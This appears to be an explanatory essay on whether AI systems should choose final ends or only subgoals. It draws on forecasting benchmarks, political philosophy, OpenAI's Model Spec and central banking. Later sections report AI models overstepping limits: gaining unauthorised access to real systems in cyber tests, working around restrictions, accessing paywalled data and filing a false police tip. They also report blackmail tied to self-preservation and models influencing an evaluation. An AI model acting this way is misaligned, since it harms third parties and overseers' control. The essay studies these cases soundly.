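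Fifteen human experts scored about 0, although they agreed with one another fairly often, so the human standard that AI has to beat may be low. But the model had a similar problem: it agreed more with the unreliable records than with the reliable ones. Tyler Dooskin attributes this to folk wisdom about what ought to win, which both the model and the people who kept the records had absorbed. The results also weaken the argument for AI that it judges more consistently than people do. When Dooskin compared the model's unanimous verdicts in a new run with those from an earlier one, all 31 that could be compared were the same, yet the unanimous verdicts in the new run did no better than guessing.

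The models may have done so much better on Kickstarter because the results there differed more. One project raised $10 and another raised $481,926, whereas two versions of a web page may perform almost equally well. If so, AI should be most useful to the foundation when the options differ greatly, and less useful for choosing between two similarly promising vaccine candidates.

### Where success has no clear measure

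Kickstarter and A/B tests both produce a number that shows who was right. Most of the tasks on which AI improved fastest also have results that are easy to check. A chess program wins or loses, and a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code. Companies use such results in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

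In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks to the AI tests run by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Newsroom America, the models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers but were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test resembles choosing a research problem, so these results count against the view that AI already sets priorities better than people in every area. They do not show that it never will, because the same models might improve with better training.

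The extrapolation is better supported for the forecasting involved in setting priorities than for the judgment, because counting deaths can't show whether the trustees give a newborn's life the right weight. An AI that learned their weights might apply them more consistently than they do, but it would still only be imitating their judgment. Showing that its judgment was better would require a standard other than the trustees' own views.

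People who expect AI to take over can fairly reply that if nothing can show that an AI weighs lives well, nothing can show that the trustees do either. Experts can be confident and agree with each other while doing no better than chance. This removes one reason for trusting human judgment, but it is no reason to expect AI's judgment to be better. The history of automation isn't one either, since the earlier successes came mostly from tasks where someone could measure how well the work was done.

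Even where AI is measurably better, organisations may be slow to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in AI does. Amodei replies that slow adoption will only delay the change, but one of his own predictions suggests that the delay can be substantial. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found in January 2026 that this had largely come true at Anthropic, but that the figure was about 20% to 40% in most other businesses. Code is easy to test, and a company can adopt an AI programmer without giving up any authority. Adoption may be slower where a board would have to give up some of its authority, as it would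 by letting an AI choose which diseases to prioritise.

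## The case that choosing ends belongs to people however capable AI becomes

A trustee could accept that an AI ranks diseases better than the board does and still refuse to let it choose. Many decisions already work this way. Your sister may know better than you which of two people you would be happier with, but she doesn't get to pick your spouse. You have standing to make that choice because it is your marriage, and you keep that standing even if you choose badly. Those who apply this reasoning to AI hold that choosing ends also depends on standing, so people keep the role even when a machine outperforms them.

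The claim that choosing ends belongs to people is about who ought to decide, and people could have that right without using it. Susskind's moral limits on automation hold up best when the arguments for them don't depend on results. There are three such arguments, from authorship, legitimacy and accountability, and they don't all protect the same people.

### Authorship

According to the authorship argument, a life is self-directed only if the person living it sets its ends, and a society only if its members do. The philosopher Sasha Mudd made a version of this argument in Aeon in October 2026. According to *Boards ask how a model performs* (Neely, 2026), Mudd traces much of the AI field back to David Hume, who thought that reason finds the means to ends it does not set. AI fits this view because engineers give a system a goal and judge it by how well it achieves that goal. Immanuel Kant thought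 that reason must also judge whether the end is worth pursuing.

Mudd argues that when people define intelligence as optimisation, they leave Kant's question to whoever controls the objective, without noticing that they have done so. Ends that nobody debates then become defaults, such as profit, speed and engagement. In her words, "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". If the malaria foundation buys software that ranks projects by deaths prevented per dollar, preventing brain damage counts for nothing in the ranking, although no trustee decided that it should.

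Mudd also worries that people who get used to machines predicting and serving their wants will lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance. In an earlier column for Prospect, she argued similarly that a society always looking for shortcuts to knowledge would weaken its capacity to learn. In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a commentary with the same title as Mudd's Aeon essay, Downes (2026) praises her account of Hume and Kant but rejects her conclusion. He adds that Hume also believed in a moral sense, which the essay leaves out. A follower of Hume can therefore also reject an end because it strikes them as cruel. That narrows the gap between Hume and Kant, but it barely weakens the authorship argument, since the moral sense would still be the person's own.

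The Kantian version relies on reason to tell good ends from bad ones, so a machine that reasons better than people might do this better too. Defenders of the authorship argument have to reply that some things lose their point when someone else does them for you. An AI may write a more graceful apology than you can, but if you forward it unread, you have hardly apologised. But if an AI's advice persuades the trustees that brain damage matters, and they now accept the reasons, the end is theirs.

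In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) disputes the idea that performing better than people makes an AI a higher kind of being. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks that calling such systems superhuman encourages people to devalue their own agency and autonomy. Vallor is right that speed and accuracy do not amount to a higher rank, but an argument that relies on what machines lack would weaken if later machines had it. The authorship argument would still apply to machines with empathy and moral intelligence, just as having those qualities doesn't entitle your sister to choose your spouse.

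The argument is strongest when people are choosing ends for their own lives, but the foundation spends its money on other people's children. A mother in a malarial district has no part in choosing the foundation's ends, whether the trustees or an AI chooses them. Authorship is a much stronger reason for her to demand a say than for the trustees to keep theirs. It also doesn't settle how much self-direction is worth compared with results, and she might gladly give up her say for a vaccine.

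### Legitimacy

Someone who holds power over other people needs a right to it, and being good at using power may not give them that right. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A state's commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. The foundation commands nobody, so Estlund's argument applies more to the health ministry of a country where the foundation works, since the ministry might make vaccination compulsory and fine people who refuse.

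Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and he calls inferring the right from the knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His argument therefore holds even if ends can be correct or incorrect.

In a post for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund tests the principle that whoever knows best may rule. Under this principle, Catholics would have a right to rule if they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were. Most people would reject this. The argument has the same form if we replace Catholics with economists, as Estlund points out, or with an AI system.

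Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He disregards objections from people who are crazy or vicious, but not from everyone who is mistaken. A reasonable citizen might suspect, for example, that highly educated people share some bias that nobody has thought to look for. That citizen could suspect the same of an AI, whose training might have given it a bias that no test has revealed.

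Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters. Flipping a coin would give all citizens an equal chance of affecting the outcome, because none would have any chance, yet hardly anyone would accept coin flips in place of elections. We want a process that is at least somewhat intelligent. So the better an AI becomes, the more a ministry loses by ignoring it, though the ministry can take its advice without giving it the power to decide.

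In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government, and that universal suffrage violates it by giving incompetent voters power over everyone else. He concedes that restricting the vote seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but considers doing so less unjust than letting everyone vote.

Brennan's principle threatens the human role less than it first appears to, because it sets only a minimum standard of competence. A minister who bans a vaccine on a hunch may fall below that standard, but a minister can choose less well than an AI and still meet it. But the minimum could rise. We would now call a doctor who ignored blood tests incompetent, though no doctor had them a few centuries ago. If excellent advice about health priorities became easy to get, a minister who ignored it might come to seem incompetent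 too.

### What people keep when they defer

When people let doctors and financial advisers make important decisions, they hand over the choice of means but keep the choice of ends and the right to stop. They can therefore refuse to let AI choose their ends, even if it is a better adviser, without being inconsistent. Estlund notes that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise. A patient can refuse an operation or find another doctor. She also decides what the treatment is for, and may prefer six months at home to nine in hospital. An investor who can't assess a bond still tells the adviser when he wants to retire and how large a loss he could bear.

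Politics is harder, because most people have never consented to the government that rules them. Even so, Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of expert rule, in a way that avoids the usual objections about disagreement and biased groups. Voters can choose representatives who know more than they do and later remove them. By the same reasoning, a parliament might let an AI set health priorities for four years and then take the power back. This is consistent with the claim that people have standing, since a right to decide normally includes a right to delegate.

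People who can't tell how well a decision is going gain little from the power to reverse it. *Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that an expert's authority is meant to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't leave them with much the same problem. Citizens who cannot judge a health policy may be no better at judging who is an expert in health policy. A track record can show them whose forecasts to trust, but not whose value judgments. Deferring to an AI about ends is therefore harder to justify than deferring about means, even for someone who trusts its forecasts completely.

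### How much understanding authority needs

If the trustees approve a ranking they don't understand, they may have authority in name only. The philosopher John Danaher sees this as the main danger of government by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he expects officials to adopt systems that are faster and more accurate than people, leaving the public unable to take part in decisions or understand them. He thinks decisions are legitimate only if the public can do both, so he concludes that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

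His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has room. Unrelated products sit side by side, and no person could keep track of where everything is, so workers need the software to find anything. They can still easily understand the purpose, which is to save space and time.

Danaher thinks an equally rough understanding would not be enough in government. Suppose a tax agency uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and citizens know only that it looks for likely tax evaders. He thinks they should know more, because people subject to coercion must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the choice, though they don't need to follow every technical detail. Even this level of understanding is hard to reach, because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers struggle to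 interpret, and the result often depends on many programs interacting. Legislators could require a human review, but the reviewers would rely on specialists to explain the system, so power would pass from the algorithm to those specialists.

Choosing ends seems to require a different kind of understanding from checking an algorithm. The trustees need to know what each option would achieve, who would lose by it, and which value judgments would change the ranking, but they don't need to know immunology or how the AI computed its forecasts. If malaria ranks first only when a case of brain damage counts at least half as much as a death, the trustees can argue about that weighting without any technical training. They could then reject the ranking for a reason, which suggests that their authority is real.

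This works only if the AI's summary is honest and complete. If it leaves out an option or misdescribes what drives the ranking, someone or something else has already narrowed the trustees' choice. A second AI could check the first, but Danaher doubts that personal AI assistants would solve the problem, because most people could not build their own and would depend on whoever did. He also cites chess teams made up of a person and a computer, where a top-ranked player could be a handicap because such players second-guessed the machine too often. That is a good reason to defer to a machine about how to reach a goal, but not about which goal to pursue.

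Danaher thinks results can sometimes outweigh legitimacy. He considers an inquiry that tortures witnesses wrong even if it finds the truth, but he also objects to a respectful procedure that clearly leads to bad decisions. Algorithms could help an understaffed tax agency raise money for public services, and they might be fairer than biased officials if their designers took care not to copy the bias. On his view, a loss of participation and understanding counts heavily against giving AI the decision, but a large enough benefit could justify some of that loss.

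### Accountability

When a choice of goal harms people, someone should have to explain it, defend it and face the consequences. Neely describes how a business can lose track of who is responsible. A team picks a measure because it is easy to collect, or a vendor supplies a default. The system does well on that measure in a trial, and a year and a half later the company can't name anyone who chose the goal. He suggests that executives should know, for every important AI system, what its goal is, who picked that goal, which costs they were willing to accept for it, and when the company will next review it.

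An AI could help with much of this by stating an objective and listing the trade-offs, but it is less clear how it could face the consequences. Parents whose child died of pneumonia after the foundation moved its money to malaria could call for a trustee to resign. If the trustees replied that the AI had chosen malaria, the parents could reasonably ask who had decided to rely on the AI.

That reply also shows how little of the human role the accountability argument protects by itself. The argument requires someone to answer for the goal, but that person need not have chosen it. A car company answers for faulty brakes that none of its directors designed, and a board could let an AI set every priority and still answer for having done so. The argument protects more of the human role if we add that it is unfair to blame people for a choice they had no real chance to examine or refuse. A board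 that must answer for its priorities would then have a claim to understand them well enough to reject them.

### Human intent and agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has written a version of this view into its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is the foundation and means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's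 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

These aims can conflict when a model thinks it knows what someone would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on this problem. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", or what a future society should choose, replaces their judgment with its own. So if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision.

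That rule applies to the malaria foundation. An AI might predict the trustees' idealised preferences (what they would want with full information and careful reflection) more accurately than the trustees could. Under the Spec, it could show them the prediction and the reasons for it, but they would still have to decide. Models should also support people's attempts to oversee them, correct them or shut them down, and should state any disagreement openly.

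But the Spec does not give everyone an equal part in choosing. OpenAI writes it and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules that users and developers cannot override as mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm. The company takes public criticism into account, but its own staff approve changes to the Spec.

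This arrangement does better on accountability than on legitimacy. Anyone can read the rules, see who wrote them and tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the limits should lie, and the models would decide them. But the public did not choose the people who approve the rules. A user who dislikes the rules can switch to another company's model, but a family affected by a ministry's use of the model cannot.

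The rule against deciding for people also applies only to the model, so a board can still give up a choice by asking for a ranking and adopting it unread. The Spec is partly a target, and in March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully follow it, partly because training lags behind revisions to the Spec and partly because models can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those in training.

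### Why a right to choose may go unused

Even a secure right to choose does not mean that people will do the choosing. A speaker at a January 2026 colloquium (University of Oxford, 2026) defines agency as the ability to take effective means to one's ends, and expects people to use AI more and more to stay competitive. He sees a dilemma between losing agency and losing autonomy. For example, a charity that sets every priority itself might save fewer children than its rivals. If it let AI set its priorities, it might save more children but choose little for itself.

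Law can protect a right without ensuring that people use it. Danaher discusses a European data protection directive, since replaced, that gave people the right to refuse significant decisions made by automated processing alone, but also let them waive that right by contract. Someone could, for example, give up the right to a human decision in exchange for a cheaper loan. Danaher doubts that people could successfully resist automated decision-making across all of government, because the technology is everywhere and often hidden.

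## Where subgoals stop and final ends begin

All three views rely on people setting the ends and AI systems finding the subgoals. A right to choose ends would protect very little if whoever carried them out could also decide what they meant. This division holds only if wanting something can be separated from working out how to get it. Often it can, but a request such as "save lives" leaves out much of what the person wants, and whoever fills in the rest sets part of the end.

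### How vague ends become specific

The idea behind the division goes back to Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". He says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

This seems right about a doctor on an ordinary working day, though the same doctor may have thought hard about ends before choosing medicine. But suppose a singer has a tumour in her throat. Surgery is the surest way to remove it, but she would lose her voice. Radiotherapy is less likely to work but would probably spare her voice. She and her doctor want her healed, but they can't choose a treatment without deciding how far being healed includes being able to sing.

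The philosopher David Wiggins argued that Aristotle's "means" cover two relations. A drug is a means to relieving pain because it causes the relief. Being able to sing is a means to a singer's recovery because it is part of what her recovery would consist of. On this reading, Aristotle allows deliberation about what an end consists of. The title of Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) contradicts Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about means, not ends.

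Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls making a vague end more definite "specification". He distinguishes it from applying a rule by deduction and from finding means to an end. Specification is possible because the ends people start with are not absolute. Someone who wants to save lives has not promised to do whatever saves the most lives in every case, so they can narrow the end without giving it up.

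In the doctoral dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson says that a person's other ends affect how they should narrow a given end. For a singer choosing between radiotherapy and surgery, her wish to perform counts in favour of radiotherapy, and her wish to see her children grow up counts in favour of surgery. Richardson asks how anyone can do so without being arbitrary, and looks for an answer in Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom.

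An AI system that receives a vague request also has to specify it before it can produce a plan. It may do this well, but if it doesn't tell anyone, the people who made the request may not notice that there was anything to decide. Richardson discusses the suspicion that people rarely deliberate about their ultimate ends. If that is true of a board of trustees, the person or system that builds its spreadsheet will make many of these decisions for it.

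### A health budget with two measures

Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programmes. The first would save 100 people who would each live another 5 years. The second would save 40 children who would each live another 60 years. The minister asks an AI which programme is better.

| | 100 people with 5 years each | 40 children with 60 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | **100** | 40 |
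| Life-years saved | 500 | **2,400** |

The AI will recommend the first programme if it counts lives and the second if it counts life-years. Better forecasts would not help, because the predicted outcomes for everyone are the same under both measures. Choosing between the measures means deciding what matters, so whoever chooses has settled part of the final end.

The minister could also count both lives saved and years gained. Suppose saving a person is worth *w* years of life, plus the years that person goes on to live. The first programme then scores 100*w* + 500, and the second, the children's programme, scores 40*w* + 2,400. They tie when 60*w* = 1,900, which makes *w* about 32 years. The children's programme scores 2,800 against 1,500 if *w* is 10, but 4,400 against 5,500 if *w* is 50.

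Settings that look technical can also define part of the final end. Economists often discount future benefits, so that a year of life counts for less the further away it is. Choosing the discount rate therefore involves judging how much later years are worth. A rate of 3% a year would cut the children's lead from 4.8 times as many life-years to about 2.4 times as many, but it would not change which programme wins on life-years.

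### A test for purely instrumental choices

One way to separate subgoals from final ends is to call a choice purely instrumental if everyone who shares the end and agrees on the facts would accept it. Choosing the cheaper of two suppliers passes this test if both offer the ministry the same drug on otherwise identical terms. Choosing whether to save the most lives or the most life-years does not, because two people who want to "save lives" and agree on the facts about every patient may still choose differently.

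The test depends on how precisely someone has stated the end. Once the minister has said that life-years are what count, choosing the children's programme becomes instrumental. An adviser could easily abuse the test by saying that anyone who rejects the recommendation never shared the end. To prevent that, people have to agree to the wording of the end before they see which option it favours.

Attitudes to risk are also part of the final end. Suppose one programme is certain to save 50 people and another has an even chance of saving 110 or nobody. The gamble saves 55 on average. Two people could agree on those odds and both want to save as many lives as possible, but only one of them might be willing to risk saving nobody. An AI that always picks the higher average therefore sides with the person who would take that risk.

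People also have more than one end. A clinic might save more lives per dollar by making its nurses work unpaid overtime, and this would pass the test if saving lives were the only end. But the minister presumably also wants nurses to be paid. So a choice can be purely instrumental to the end someone mentioned without being purely instrumental to everything they care about.

Still, the test doesn't require people to settle every question about their values in advance. An AI could work out its recommendation under each reading of the end that the minister finds reasonable, and ask only when the recommendations differ. If the minister isn't sure what *w* should be but is confident that it is below 20, the AI would recommend the children's programme on every reading and wouldn't need to ask. Most of the small choices in a plan, such as which refrigerator to buy or which day to hold a clinic,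 probably pass the test in this way, but it is hard to notice the few that don't.

### Ends that people find along the way

So far the end has come first, even if it started out vague. But two lines of thought suggest that people often get their ends while doing something else.

Frankfurt's *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009) begins from the usual distinction between means and ends. But having a final end can itself be useful. MacIver (2025), summing up Frankfurt's view on a personal blog, says that people take on final ends for an instrumental reason, to avoid boredom. Someone who has just retired might take up gardening out of boredom, and a few years later want the garden to do well for its own sake.

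This complicates the division of work. Suppose the retired person asks an AI for help with empty days, and it suggests gardening. The AI is looking for a means to an end that the person gave it, and the person is free to refuse. But gardening then becomes a new final end for the person, which they might never have had if the AI had suggested the piano.

James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, questioned whether people's purposes come before their choices. *The Technology of Foolishness*, a summary of his argument, lists the "preexistence of purpose" among three articles of faith in modern society. This is the belief that we begin with goals, choose based on them, and can explain our actions adequately only by referring to them. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) attributes to him the view that goals are unstable and inconsistent, so organisations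 need "sensible foolishness" as well as rational procedure. Parents already expect children's goals to change and improve through play, so they provide toys without asking what the play is meant to achieve.

The malaria foundation might discover an end in the same way. Its staff go to villages to run a vaccine trial and find that mothers lose weeks of wages caring for sick children. The trustees had only wanted fewer children to die, but now they start to care about the mothers' wages too. If AI systems had run the trial and reported only deaths and side effects, the trustees might never have learned that they cared about this. So people who hand over all of the means could lose one of the ways they acquire ends, even if the AI never makes a choice that fails the test. The foundation could reduce this risk by sending trustees to the villages or by asking the AI to report anything surprising,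 although the AI would then be deciding what is likely to surprise them.

### How central banks divide goals from instruments

Governments and central banks have divided decisions in a similar way for decades. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A bank has goal independence if it sets the final goals of monetary policy, for example by deciding that stable prices matter less than stable output. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its goals. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals precisely. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

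Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have a clear mandate and to answer for their actions. Mishkin (2018) similarly argues that in a democracy the government should, if possible, set the central bank's goals. In Britain, the Chancellor sets an inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it.

Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, marked 20 years of the British arrangement with a speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, in which he judged that the distinction had stood up well. Anyone can compare inflation with the target almost in real time. The bank has considerable influence over inflation, so it is fair to hold it responsible, and its officials appear regularly before a committee of Parliament. Inflation stayed above the target from mid-2010 to mid-2012, yet expectations of future inflation remained steady and the government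 did not raise the target to fit. Debelle admits that his favourable assessment rests mostly on assertion, since nobody can know what would have happened under a less independent bank.

Even here, choosing how to use the instruments means choosing part of the goal. Suppose inflation is 6% and the target is 2%. The bank has to decide how quickly to bring inflation down, and the faster it does, the more output the country loses. Two people could want 2% inflation and agree on the economics but disagree about how many jobs are worth losing to get there a year sooner. Setting interest rates therefore fails the test unless the government has also said how to make that trade-off.

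Debelle and Fischer report that Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point by which its central bank, the Bundesbank, reduced inflation in the 1980s. In the United States the figure was about 1.8%. Differences between the two economies may explain some of the gap, so the figures don't show that the Bundesbank cared less about jobs. But Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank isolated from political pressure should not decide alone how much output to give up for lower inflation.

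The line has become less clear since 2008. Central banks now also pursue financial stability, a goal that Debelle says has mostly stayed vague. People agree that the financial system was unstable in 2008, but not on which elements of stability matter. When central banks buy assets to stimulate the economy, they may raise house prices, which helps homeowners. Debelle notes that interest rates have always favoured some groups over others, but he thinks larger effects of this kind could weaken the case for letting central banks choose their instruments freely.

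He also describes how a narrow mandate can push a central bank too far. After the financial crisis, governments mostly left it to central banks to support demand. If a bank could do anything more to meet its goals, however small the effect, it came under pressure to do it.

A government can deal with some of these gaps by choosing the right central banker. In a model by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, which Debelle and Fischer discuss, the government appoints someone who is especially averse to inflation and lets that person respond to events. But in the model, appointing someone who cares only about low and stable inflation is a mistake, because they would sacrifice too much output. Likewise, an AI that considers only its principal's stated target will make poor choices wherever that target leaves something out.

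### Why different ends lead to similar subgoals

Even a perfectly clear end can lead to subgoals that nobody asked for. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different final ends would have reason to gain resources, stay in existence, and keep those ends unchanged. If someone switches an agent off, it usually can't finish what it was doing, and if someone changes its ends, it will probably stop working toward the old ones.

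The argument about resources doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Let *A* be the set of results it could bring about with the money it has, and *B* the set it could bring about with more. If getting the extra money costs nothing and the agent can leave it unspent, everything in *A* is also in *B*. For any measure *u* of how good a result is, the best result in *B* is then at least as good as the best in *A*:

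max *u* over *B* ≥ max *u* over *A*

Agents that want different things would often agree on a subgoal. Suppose there are ten possible projects, nine of which need a laboratory and one of which requires giving it up. If ten agents each want a different project, nine will want to keep the laboratory.

However, getting resources usually requires giving something up, and people don't assign ends at random. As Drexler replied, the argument applies mainly to open-ended goals, such as reducing child deaths as far as possible.

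If the argument is right, it is hard to tell what an agent wants from its early steps. A foundation that wants fewer children to die and a foundation that wants its name on hospitals would both raise money and hire good accountants. Subgoals that make sense for one end can also damage others. An AI running the malaria trials might run them better if it controlled the whole budget of a local hospital, but the trustees presumably also want the hospital to treat broken legs.

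Researchers have seen AI models do some of these things in tests, but the cause is uncertain. Anthropic has described case studies in which models acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. A model might do this because it has worked out that doing so would help with some further goal, or because it is imitating what it has read. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced one well-known case, in which Claude used blackmail, to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. If imitation was the cause, the blackmail case is weak evidence for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

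### Working around restrictions

In several incidents during 2026, AI systems kept to their task but caused trouble by how they pursued it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

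When Anthropic examined its cybersecurity incidents in September, it found that the models had pursued nothing beyond the exercises and had sometimes tried to stop. But confusion about the facts did not fully explain what they did. When researchers edited one transcript to give stronger signs that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 treated real harm as more likely but kept attacking.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and accessing paywalled data. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal effects. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), most were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping"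 when it cannot complete a task as given.

A person who asks an AI for some data usually also wants to obey the law and pay what they owe. Restrictions are one way people express such ends without repeating them in every request. An AI that persists by working around a restriction acts as if finishing the task mattered more than those ends, a priority its principals may never have agreed to. It changes the balance between the ends they already had, even though it has not acquired a new final end. This is easy to mistake for purely instrumental behaviour because the AI is still pursuing the goal that someone gave it.

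In one case, people left even the choice of task to the AI. Anthropic asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Whoever set up the exercise probably thought of the example tasks as a detail, but some possible tasks could affect a murder investigation and a grieving family.

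### What would show that the division holds

Researchers could test the division by hiding choices like the one between lives and life-years in long planning tasks. They would count how often an AI makes the choice without mentioning it and how often it asks. They would also have to count unnecessary questions, since a system that asked the minister about every refrigerator would be useless even if it never made a hidden choice on its own.

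In another test, researchers would give AI systems from different companies the same end and the same facts. If one system consistently favoured older patients and another favoured children, the choice between them would depend on something other than the minister's instructions. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the division holds, because systems trained on similar text could fill a gap in the instructions in the same way. The researchers could then change the stated end and keep the facts the same. A system that kept recommending the same programme after the minister switched the end from saving lives to saving life-years would not be taking its end from the minister.

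The most important question about restrictions is how often an AI stops when it should. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic was still searching a much larger pool of transcripts in October. Twenty workarounds would be alarming if Claude had met a restriction a hundred times, but much less so if it had met one a million times and otherwise stopped. A count of the times Claude met a restriction and stopped would be more useful than further examples of workarounds.

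## Tests of whether AI can pick research worth doing

Researchers have measured the choice of research problems better than any other part of goal-setting, because evidence of whether the choice was good often emerges later. Since 2025 several groups have tested how well AI models choose. In some studies the models did little better than chance, in one they beat experts, and in another they reached about a fifth of the human level.

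Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they judge which idea was better. Some use experts' preferences, some use what scientists in the field went on to do, and others use what happened after someone tried or published the idea. Most of the studies use machine-learning research, because its papers are public and its experiments are fairly quick. They are weaker evidence about fields such as malaria vaccines, where a result can take years.

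### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

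The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. No other model clearly beat chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by ten points, so even Fable 5's ten-point lead over chance is narrow.

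The human figure also needs care, because no group of people sat the test. Baig and colleagues instead compared the preferences in the test with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, often using a different person's score for each proposal. Agreement was higher, at 83%, on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but these are pairs that somebody found easy. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time.

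Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. These last two kinds match the economists' distinction between prediction and judgment. A better forecast could settle the disagreements about predictions, but not those about weights.

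Fable 5's score may also understate what it can do. It was told not to dwell on how well each proposal answered its question, but it did anyway. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69%, which implies that it got most of the other 18 pairs wrong. This habit is probably easier to train away than a general lack of taste. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

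A more basic skill is telling whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each plan was sound. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the plans that the conference's reviewers had rated as weak. When told to be strict, the models approved only 19.9% of the weak plans, but their approval of good plans also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. The stricter instruction made most models reject more plans of both kinds without making them better at telling good plans from weak ones.

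The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so some of the flaws may have been visible only in hindsight. To check, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans those researchers thought unsound. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the study does not show how well a second expert would have done. The models did detect gross errors. When the team planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 good plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The malaria foundation could use such a model to catch a badly broken trial design, but it shouldn't treat the model's approval as a reason to fund a trial.

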